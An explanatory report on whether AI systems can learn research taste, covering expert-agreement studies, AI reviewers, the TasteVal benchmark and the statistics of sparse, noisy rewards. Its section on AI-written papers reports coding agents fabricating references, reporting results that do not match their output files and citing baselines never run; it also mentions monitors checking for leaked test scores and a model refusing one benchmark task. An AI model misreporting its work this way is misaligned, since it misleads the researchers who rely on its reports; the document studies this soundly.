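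Fable also seemed to underuse its own judgments of novelty. When it was asked separately which proposal was more novel, its answers had a correlation of 0.36 with the researchers' preferences but only 0.12 with its own. So part of the gap may come from how models weigh a proposal's qualities, which could be easier to fix than an inability to recognize them.

The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers discussed their judgments and the models didn't. When readers on the forum LessWrong pointed this out, a *TASTE* co-author agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. A single researcher before discussion might not have beaten Fable.

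Baig and colleagues conclude that measuring models' ability at this kind of research will probably continue to require human data, though they expect future models could close the gap. Their conclusion is about measurement and doesn't imply that training requires human data. A developer could train taste on experiment results and use TASTE only to check whether the skill carried over to safety research, though nobody knows yet whether it would.

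### How often experts agree

The 77% comes from pairs chosen because one researcher had a strong opinion, so it overstates how often experts agree in general. The initial 53% is roughly in line with other evidence. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees made different decisions on 23% of them. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports nearly the same result from a smaller experiment in 2014.

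The two committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists. Experts are fairly good at recognizing weak papers but much less reliable at picking out the best ones. This is a problem for a reward based on expert ratings, because taste matters most when a few ideas account for most of the value.

Even co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time when they ranked the papers they had written together.

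Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the TASTE discussions by their main cause. In about a third, somebody had misread the proposal, the text was confusing, or one researcher didn't know about earlier work. More careful reading won't settle another 44%, in which the researchers had different expectations about techniques or future AI systems, or gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality.

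### Learning one researcher's taste

If researchers want different things, a developer can train a separate idea generator for each, as Gu and colleagues did for two PhD researchers in TIGER. Each researcher rated five ideas for each of 400 real research requests. In the final test, each compared pairs of ideas, one from their own generator and one from GPT-4.1, an older but much more general OpenAI model. The first researcher preferred the personal generator in 19 of 30 pairs and the second in 17 of 30. If both had chosen at random, the personal generators would have won at least 36 of the 60 pairs about 8% of the time.

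In the tests with an AI judge, penalties for general weaknesses contributed more to the improvement than learned taste did. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, chose the full system over one trained without any taste reward in 51 of 76 comparisons, but removing the penalties worsened the results more.

Rating 2,000 ideas is a lot of work for one person. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, needed only 15 comparisons from each of seven quantum-algorithm researchers. Their system first scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and depth. It then computes

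preference for A over B = sum of weight × (A's score − B's score) + adjustments for special cases

The weights and adjustments start the same for everyone, and the 15 comparisons personalize them. Hindsight helps set these shared starting values. During training, a "teacher" model receives information about what happened after each proposal, such as results, reviews and later papers, and rewrites the scoring guide where the guide led to mistakes. The finished system uses only the proposal and the literature available at the time.

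The system scored 0.693 on ten new comparisons per researcher, compared with 0.642 for the best alternative. The measure counts an answer only if the system gives the same one when the two options are swapped, and it gives more weight to confident preferences. However, the shared part of the system scored 0.680 without any personal data, so the personal data added roughly one correct answer across the 70 test comparisons.

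This result counts against the view that experts must supply the training signal. The system learned its shared preferences from a panel of language models with access to hindsight, and those preferences predicted the experts' choices almost as well as the personalized version did. The test is small, and two of the researchers made opposite choices about the same proposals. But much of what a developer would pay experts to provide may already be available from other sources.

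### Whether ratings cap a system at human level

A model that perfectly reproduces one person's preferences can't improve on them. Combining ratings from several people can give better judgments than any one person's, as long as there is a right answer and the raters make different mistakes.

Suppose that three raters each pick the better of two proposals 77% of the time. (This borrows the TASTE figure for illustration. That figure measures agreement, and two people can agree and both be wrong.) If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are right is

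0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 ≈ 0.87

With eleven raters, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. A reward model trained on such votes could have better judgment than any individual rater. Citations pool many more judgments in a similar way.

Adding raters improves accuracy less when they make the same errors. Suppose each rater is right on 77% of pairs, but on 15% of pairs all raters are wrong for the same reason, such as a mistaken belief about how future models will work, and their other errors are independent. A majority of three is then right on only 83% of pairs, and adding more raters can't raise that above 85%. If all their errors were shared, adding raters wouldn't improve accuracy at all.

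In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to imitate chess games between human players. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, reached about 1500 when they always chose the move to which they assigned the highest probability. This works like a vote, because players tend to agree on good moves but make different blunders. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them, and the researchers found that the effect depends on varied data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) makes this condition more precise by requiring the experts' errors to be uncorrelated.

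Research judgments probably meet this condition less well than chess moves do. A vote can remove misreadings because they are mostly independent, but researchers in one field read the same papers and often share assumptions, as physicists once shared a belief in the aether. In TASTE, averaging a researcher's score with a partner's didn't improve agreement with outsiders (57%, compared with 59% before), whereas discussion raised it to 68%. The samples are small, and an average of two isn't a majority vote, but the results suggest that people share some useful information only when they explain their reasons.

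A system trained on expert ratings can become better than an individual expert, but the ratings make it hard to overcome mistakes that the whole field makes, which a superhuman AI researcher would need to do.

### Whether AI reviewers can replace experts

If AI systems could review research as well as experts do, developers could get as many ratings as they wanted. On some measures, AI systems already do. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that predicted conference decisions with 69% balanced accuracy, compared with 66% for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers.

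Matching noisy decisions is weak evidence of good reviewing, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, examined the criticisms themselves rather than the final verdicts. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper averaged 48.2%. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, which probably helped them avoid minor points, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that only people can review research well.

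AI reviewers are much more alike than human reviewers. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two people. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found less diversity among AI reviewers of papers from the ICLR conference. If their errors overlap as well, a panel of ten AI reviewers may be little better than one.

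A more serious problem appears when AI reviewers judge AI-written papers. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers, from initial idea to finished text. An AI reviewer that saw only the papers scored them out of 10. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and the researchers checked the work themselves.

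| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that didn't match the actual work | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Judged by their text alone, Claude Code's papers looked slightly better than the average human submission to ICLR, which scored 5.42. But after inspecting the work, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. Some papers reported results that didn't match the output files, and Kimi Code sometimes reported baselines it had never run. Codex's papers were the most honest, but 41% of them relied on experiments too small to support much of a conclusion.

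The AI reviewer given only the text was also weak at separating good human-written papers from bad ones. It scored accepted ICLR papers 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. That comparison favors the humans, because their scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted.

Many of the failures here had little to do with taste. Checking whether a number in a paper matches a results file takes patience and access to the file, and AI reviewers with that access became noticeably stricter. But Zhang and colleagues found that even these reviewers were too generous by human standards, and gave credit for honestly reported negative results that people wouldn't count as a strength. In *MLReplicate* (2026), human experts also judged AI-written papers much more harshly than three automated reviewers did. *FARS* (2026), another automated research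 system, used human reviewers because automated ones weren't designed to catch fabricated results.

AI reviewers seem to be weakest on the qualities that matter most for choosing problems. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), they focus less on novelty than people do, and rewriting a paper's rhetoric without changing its content can change their scores. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three language models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR submissions. None of the models reproduced the difference in human ratings between ordinary accepted papers and those chosen for talks. However, the NeurIPS committees agreed so poorly about their best papers that it is unclear how much of that difference reflects quality.

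If an AI reviewer's score were the reward, training would reinforce any fabricated results that the reviewer missed. The same would happen with human reviewers because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. They therefore don't think direct training on expert feedback is enough for the hardest research judgments, even though they see no experiment that could replace it. As alternatives, they discuss breaking a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check, or training on easier tasks in the hope that good judgment carries over.

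## The case that taste improves with general ability

If good judgment carries over from easier tasks, taste may not need its own reward. Each generation of AI systems is better at reasoning, statistics and recalling the literature, and researchers rely mostly on those skills when deciding what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this when they gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have the other skills of a great researcher.

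Evidence from the other approaches is mixed. GPT-5.4 predicted citations in computer science better than Tong and colleagues' specially trained judge, but Lin and colleagues' trained model proposed better experiments than GPT-6 Sol, which is far more capable in general. So training with a dedicated reward can improve taste, but it might only speed up improvement that would have come with general ability anyway.

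### An outside reward as an anchor

Late feedback has been less of an obstacle to training long chains of reasoning than people once feared. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was scored on little more than its final answers, yet it became more accurate as its responses grew from a few hundred tokens to about ten thousand. Late feedback is also a common reason to doubt that general training could produce taste, because when a research project takes months and ends in a single number, it is hard to tell which of the many decisions along the way were good. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero result suggests that this doubt may be too pessimistic as well.

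One explanation is that the model learns its own evaluator. Whenever it drops one approach for another, it implicitly judges an unfinished attempt. Rewarding correct final answers strengthens the judgments that led to them, and the model can then apply those judgments to partial attempts that no outside check ever scores. On this account, the outside reward only has to be good enough to keep the evaluator's errors from building up, so it can sometimes be wrong and doesn't have to measure taste. People seem to learn in a similar way. A mathematician gets a feel for promising proofs through noisy, incomplete feedback from teachers, colleagues and failed attempts.

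Training can also improve how a language model explores. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, learned to judge positions, but it looked ahead using a fixed search procedure. A language model explores by writing out its reasoning. When training raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt, it also reinforces how the model framed the problem and which intermediate results it worked out.

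On this view, the most important factor is agency, meaning how much control the model has over its exploration before it gets feedback, because training improves only the decisions the model makes. A student who carries out somebody else's plan mostly learns to carry out plans, whereas one who picks a question, designs the experiment and sees the result learns something about which questions are worth asking.

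The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein found an example of this in kittens. They raised the kittens in pairs, with one walking around a chamber while the other rode in a gondola and saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement.

If agency matters most, developers should give models whole projects to direct, even if the reward at the end is crude, and worry less about scoring individual ideas precisely. Few of the systems trained so far get this practice. Austin's outer agent, for instance, submits one training plan and cannot revise it.

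The kittens are only an analogy, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from problems with checkable answers. A model working on mathematics can often test a conjecture on a small example within seconds, but an evaluator that misjudges which research directions are promising might get no correction for months.

### Why current training may not be enough

The emphasis on agency is also a reason to doubt that AI systems will pick up taste from their current training. During pre-training, by far the longest phase, a model predicts text that people wrote and, like the kitten in the gondola, has no influence over what it sees next. It starts to act and learn from the results only in later phases.

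Training after pre-training may come too late to change a model much, because pre-training has already committed most of the network to predicting text. Later training usually changes the weights only slightly, so it may sharpen existing abilities without creating new ones. It is unclear how strict this limit is, since small changes in the weights can produce large changes in behavior.

Another obstacle is that good researchers think in concepts they had to learn to trust. A chess player who thinks about "king safety" can avoid searching through thousands of moves, but learns whether the concept helps only by playing many games. New research concepts are harder to evaluate because researchers don't find out whether one is useful until long after they adopt it.

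The best taste also sometimes means rejecting what everyone else takes for granted. Einstein kept both Maxwell's theory of light and the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all steadily moving observers, and gave up the idea that time is universal, which seemed more certain than either. A system trained mostly to imitate human writing may have difficulty rejecting such assumptions.

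Taste may go out of date, because much of it consists of rules of thumb from past experiments, which become less reliable as a field changes. A model that had learned everything in every textbook would still need new experience with experiments to keep up.

If these arguments are right, models trained in the usual way should, roughly speaking, lag on research judgment, especially where it calls for originality, even as they improve at mathematics and coding.

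### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of Anthropic staff. It used real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher began an unproductive detour, showed several Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

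At moments where the researcher had gone wrong, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, beat it 64% of the time. That is a sizable improvement in five months, but the researcher's mistakes made these choices easier to beat. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The comparison between older and newer models is more informative than the comparison with the researcher because both models faced the same moments, although a Claude judge may favor suggestions from models that reason similarly.

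### How TasteVal measures experimental taste

Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research provided a much stronger test in October 2026. Their benchmark, TasteVal, runs the experiments that models propose and scores the results, so nobody has to judge whether an idea was good. Three of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model supported its design.

The model under test plays the Researcher and leaves the implementation to the Coder. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether it is working for a person or a machine. Two automatic monitors enforce the division of labor, and one also checks the Coder's reports for leaked test scores.

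Jaffe and Sherburn created the eight tasks from scratch and keep them secret so that solutions can't end up in training data. (The multilingual data task described earlier is a sample they left out of the benchmark.) The tasks include choosing pre-training data, pre-training and fine-tuning language models, modeling human preferences, and making models resist prompts designed to trick them. The best possible score on each task is far above what the experts achieved, which leaves room to measure better researchers.

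Each run allows the Researcher 40 hours of computing on a single H100 GPU, within 120 hours of real time. It can run only one experiment at a time, but there is no separate limit on how much it can think during those 120 hours. It sees its scores on a validation set during the run, but its final score comes from a hidden test set.

The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reviewing the relevant literature. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, though many researchers now do so in their ordinary work.

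The expert baseline for each task is the best attempt among about three experts, while each model's score is its average over six attempts. The comparison therefore favors the humans.

### The compute multiplier

TasteVal measures taste by how little computing a Researcher needs:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score ÷ model's GPU hours to reach the same score

Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run. They count the weaker run's whole budget, but only the hours the stronger run took to reach that score.

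Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. A model passes that score after 20 hours and ends at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If a weaker model uses all 40 hours to reach a score the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean getting it with half as many GPUs, because a researcher can learn from each result when experiments run one after another, but not when they run in parallel.

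The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a model that is twice as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another scores 1. With eight tasks, a tenfold change on one of them changes the overall figure by a third. Multipliers on different tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more, which is the main reason the intervals are wide.

The method also has trouble measuring models far from the expert's level. A model that never matches the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier however bad it is, and one that beats the expert's best score gets no credit for the margin. To extend the scale, Jaffe and Sherburn compare older models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0. They then use models that can be measured against two of these reference points to convert all the results into human units.

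### Models overtake the experts

The table shows 8 of the 20 models in the main test. The last column measures the final result regardless of compute, on a scale where a deliberately weak starting solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
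| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best expert, and the interval for its compute multiplier lies entirely above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven hardly changes its multiplier (2.25). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary.

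Older models such as o1 typically used the budget to adjust the settings of their first working solution, while newer ones keep finding improvements for longer. After the first 30 hours of computing, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen solution, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Fable still managed its experiments less carefully than the best humans did. It rarely repeated runs, bundled several training runs into one experiment, and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. The humans usually changed one thing at a time.

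Before December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months, which is 1.8-fold growth per year. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), which is 16-fold growth per year. Final scores doubled every 14.6 months across both periods.

Part of the difference probably comes from diminishing returns. Suppose an expert's score is 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.8 has a multiplier of 0.25, and one that finishes at 1.0 has a multiplier of 1, so a score only a quarter higher gives a multiplier four times as large. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold and the final score about 1.6-fold.

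The multiplier is still meaningful, because saving compute is valuable exactly when further improvements require a lot of it. But a doubling every three months could come from fairly steady progress in the quality of results, as models reach the stage where even experts improve slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the trend with smaller budgets, the doubling time got longer, which fits this explanation. With budgets of 10 hours or more, it stayed within the original interval.

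Separating the Researcher from the Coder doesn't seem to have hurt the models' performance. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder.

### More thinking and better predictions

If experimental taste is largely general reasoning applied to experiments, a model should show more of it when it thinks for longer. This held for Claude Opus 5.0, whose multiplier rose from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, with the same weights.

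Jaffe and Sherburn then made Opus think even more by requiring it to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. On six tasks, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at the ordinary maximum, at 53% higher cost. The interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so the benefit of this last step is uncertain.

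A researcher who can accurately predict how an experiment will turn out can save compute by not running it. To test this skill separately, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from the main runs and asked models to predict each validation score from a description of the experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same run. They divided each error by the average change between earlier scores in that run. If scores had changed by an average of 0.02 between experiments, a prediction that was off by 0.01 would have an error of 0.5.

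Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608. Random variation between identical runs prevents the error from falling below about 0.211. The best models have closed half of the gap between these figures, and the average error has been falling by only about 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

So prediction has improved much more slowly than the compute multiplier, and can't be the main reason the multiplier rose so suddenly. Models may have become better at working around their uncertainty, for example by choosing experiments that would be useful whatever their results.

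### Whether the trend is a by-product

The results count against the prediction that models trained in the usual way would lag on research judgment, at least for experiments with a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that experimental taste may have improved as a by-product of general progress. If so, it could improve faster once companies train for it directly.

Some evidence supports the view that taste improves with general ability. The tasks are new and secret, so no model could have been trained on them. Making the same model think longer raised its multiplier without further training, as one would expect if taste draws on general reasoning. The multiplier also rises with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability from the research group Epoch AI.

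But that relationship also changed in December 2025. Up to the release of GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index. Since then it has doubled with every 4.6 points, so on a logarithmic scale, each point of general ability now comes with more than three times as much improvement in taste as before.

This slope shouldn't have changed if taste improved with general ability at a steady rate. Perhaps running a long series of experiments requires a level of reliability that models reached only recently. Diminishing returns in the experts' scores could also explain some of the change. Or AI companies may have started training their models on research tasks around that time.

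Outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from general ability or from direct training, because the companies don't publish the full list of tasks and rewards they use. A company that had rewarded its models for good experiments all year would produce the same curve as one that had never done so. Keeping the eight tasks secret prevents models from practicing on those tasks, but not on hundreds of similar ones.

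Whether TasteVal supports training taste without human judgment depends on how Claude Opus 5.5 learned to choose experiments. If it learned from general training, this part of taste doesn't need a dedicated reward. If Anthropic trained it on measured results, TasteVal is evidence for outcome rewards, and if human experts rated its proposals, TasteVal is evidence for expert ratings. A clean test would compare two models of equal general ability, only one of which had trained on research tasks.

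### Taste or metric optimization

Another objection to TasteVal is that it measures skill at raising a score. Every task has a validation score that closely resembles the final test, usually takes less than 10 minutes to compute and has little noise. Researchers at the frontier often have no such score and must decide what counts as progress. A system could do well on TasteVal by trying sensible variations and keeping whatever works, without much insight into why it works.

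Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. They attribute progress so far mainly to "shallow and moderate optimization", such as tuning settings and adapting known methods, and warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

In another experiment that bears on the objection, they hid the validation set and the scoring method for four tasks and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Having a score to aim at seems to account for about half of the measured efficiency, although with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score when they worked, so comparing them with the models in this experiment is unfair to the models.

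Opus 5.0 was about 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when the models could see the score and about 9.5 times as efficient when they couldn't. The gap didn't shrink when the score was hidden, as it should have if newer models had only become better at chasing a visible number. Without the score, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden dataset, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Deciding what to measure is part of experimental taste, and the newer model was better at it.

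The evidence on novelty fits the objection better. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes:

- Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe.
- Composed submissions combine known components in a new way.
- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one known component.
- Invented submissions contain a structural component that doesn't exist in the literature.

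None of the 540 submissions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ones. But more efficient runs contained more composed and modified work. Most submissions from runs with multipliers below 0.5 were tuned, while most from runs above that level were composed. Models before GPT-5.6 Sol rarely produced modified submissions.

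The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A few days with one GPU may be too little for anyone to invent a new component, or inventing one may be a poor use of those resources when a clever combination of existing components is enough. The test can't show whether models would invent something when a problem required it, or whether experts are more original.

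Other fields and tests suggest that general ability improves some parts of taste much faster than others. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six current models wrote from the literature available in 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Like other measures based on the published record, this comparison penalizes good ideas that nobody pursued.

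Claude Fable 5.1 scored above the expert baseline on TasteVal, but the closely related Fable 5 agreed with experts only 60% of the time on the safety proposals that Baig and colleagues collected.

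## How much can be learned from sparse, slow and noisy results

TasteVal's runs fit within 40 GPU-hours and produce scores with little noise. In frontier research, by contrast, most bold projects fail, small gains can be luck, and a single experiment can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. These difficulties limit training in different ways, so it helps to estimate the size of each before discussing remedies.

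### How little one result can teach

A result that is simply a success or a failure carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is easy to guess. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, then, as *bits per sample* explains, the most a model can learn from it on average is

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether an attempt succeeded gives an average of 1 bit of information if half of all attempts succeed, 0.47 bits if one in ten does, and about 0.08 bits if one in a hundred does. The average falls because most attempts then fail, and an expected failure teaches little.

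Suppose a lab has 1,000 equally plausible rules for choosing experiments, and only one of them is right. Identifying it takes about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000). The lab would need at least 10 projects if each had a 50% chance of success, or at least 124 if each had a 1% chance. Real training does worse than these minimums. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 85% of GRPO groups of 16 attempts would contain no success (0.99¹⁶), so the model would learn nothing from them.

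When a model finds out only whether a project succeeded, longer projects give it less information per token. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a model learning to predict text gets about 3 bits of information from every token, even late in training. A model that writes a million tokens before finding out whether it succeeded gets at most one bit from all of them.

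The final reward also doesn't show which decision led to it. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that if training passes this reward back to every step, it reinforces useless actions in successful projects and suppresses useful ones in failed projects. The problem is worst for early choices, whose effects may appear only many steps later, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026). This makes taste harder to train, because taste matters most at the start of a project.

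In the earlier example of a training run that combined ten changes, a win made it about two-thirds likely that any particular change had helped. If a project depends on 100 decisions, each equally likely to add a point or take one away, a win raises that probability from 50% to only 54%.

Yet reinforcement learning works much better on language models than these calculations imply, sometimes producing large gains in as few as ten training steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests this is because all the information in a reward is about succeeding at the task, even though a reward supplies far fewer bits than ordinary text. Most of the information in text concerns details that don't matter to the task, such as the exact wording of a sentence. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it more information per attempt but works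 less well than reinforcement learning.

The explanation only holds if the model can already almost do the task. That is encouraging for ordinary experimental taste, because current models have read the literature and many of their ideas work. But training is unlikely to teach a model to propose an idea so original that it would come up once in a million attempts, because training can't reward an idea the model never proposes.

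A measured score can carry more than one bit. If the true values of ideas and the noise in the scores both follow bell curves, one score carries

information = ½ log₂(1 + (spread of true values ÷ spread of noise)²)

A noisy score gives about 1.7 bits of information about an idea's quality if the ideas vary in quality three times as much as the noise, but only 0.16 bits if they vary half as much. A finely graded score is therefore not much use when the noise is large.

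### Telling a gain from luck

To compare two training recipes, a researcher runs each several times with different random seeds. The number of runs needed for each recipe, or "arm", is roughly

n ≈ 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² ÷ Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, and Δ is the true difference between the recipes. The two z values depend on the error rates the researcher will accept. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. If Δ is half of σ, then σ² ÷ Δ² is 4 and n is 2 × 7.85 × 4, or about 63.

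| True difference, compared with run-to-run spread | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| Equal | 16 |
| Half | 63 |
| A quarter | 252 |
| A tenth | 1,570 |

The same formula applies to long projects, where all the other decisions act as noise. If 100 decisions each raise or lower a project's score by one point, measuring the effect of one decision takes about 390 projects per arm. A lab could use the same projects to study all 100 decisions by varying each one independently, but few labs run 780 long projects.

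*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) gives a version of the formula for paired comparisons, in which both arms use the same seeds. The number of pairs needed is (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V ÷ Δ², where V is the variance of the difference within a pair. If sharing seeds reduces the standard deviation of that difference to half of σ, a researcher can detect an effect of the same size with 8 pairs, or 16 runs instead of 126.

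### What counts as a record

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) shows how much the rule for accepting a result matters. The AI company ran 18 models on a version of the nanoGPT contest in which the aim is to reach an error of 3.28 in the fewest training steps, rather than the least time. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds and get an average error below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average was exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about one time in a thousand.

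That margin implies a run-to-run spread of about 0.0013. If one run below 3.28 were enough, a recipe with a true average of 3.281 would pass more than one time in five.

The starting recipe qualified for the public leaderboard at 3,250 steps but needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's rule. GPT-5.5's best recipe took 3,234 steps, which is 56 fewer than the starting recipe under the same rule but only 16 fewer than the leaderboard figure. A reward based on the leaderboard figure would undervalue small improvements like this one by a factor of three or more. The choice of baseline makes little difference for Claude Fable 5, which got down to 2,726 steps.

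Strong and weak models also handled noise differently. Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise independently, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, the agent also discovered that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the result only a little, which makes paired comparisons possible. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed, while stronger ones tried borderline ideas on three seeds and ran eight only when it seemed worthwhile.

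So models can learn to deal with noise, but the study's own results were noisy. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model with the same software typically differed by about 54 steps, almost as much as GPT-5.5's whole improvement.

### Keeping the lucky winner

Noise does more damage when a system tests many ideas and builds on whichever scores best. Suppose it tries 16 ideas once each, and the standard deviation of their true values is half that of the noise, σ. The winner will look about 2σ better than the average idea, but its true advantage averages only 0.4σ, and the rest is luck. Selection still helps, since 0.4σ is almost half of the 0.88σ a perfect judge would gain on average by picking the best of the 16.

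*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports something similar in agents that improve their work over many rounds. Single selection steps picked the better version about as often as chance would, and most of the recorded gains disappeared on careful retesting. Runs that started from the same place diverged until their true results had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 percentage points.

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a system that immediately accepts any improvement of more than 2σ. It repeats a smaller improvement with a new seed and keeps it only if both runs beat the current best. If the system knows the current best's true score, a change that does nothing still passes about 26% of the time, compared with 50% if it accepted any better score.

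Training doesn't require certainty about each idea, though. If two ideas differ by half the run-to-run spread, a single run of each identifies the better one 64% of the time. Over thousands of comparisons the errors mostly cancel, so a developer would usually learn more from testing 126 ideas once each than from testing two ideas 63 times each. The errors cancel less well under methods that reward the best attempt, such as TTT-Discover, because the best of many noisy scores is often high by luck.

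Results may also be noisiest where research taste matters most. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), repeated runs of Claude Opus 4.6 produced similar gains when the improvement came from engineering, but more variable gains when it came from a new insight. That comparison covers only six benchmarks.

### What the results would cost

Suppose training takes 1,000 steps, each step has 16 attempts, and each attempt uses 40 hours on an H100 GPU, like a TasteVal run. The total is

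1,000 × 16 × 40 = 640,000 H100-hours

At $2.50 an hour, this costs $1.6 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. The 16,000 results would also be far more feedback than any person gets. A researcher who gets four real results a year would see 160 in a 40-year career.

Time is a separate constraint, because each step can't start until the previous step's results are in. If every attempt runs on one GPU, 1,000 steps take 40,000 hours, or more than four and a half years. Splitting each attempt across eight GPUs with no loss of efficiency would shorten this to about seven months at the same cost.

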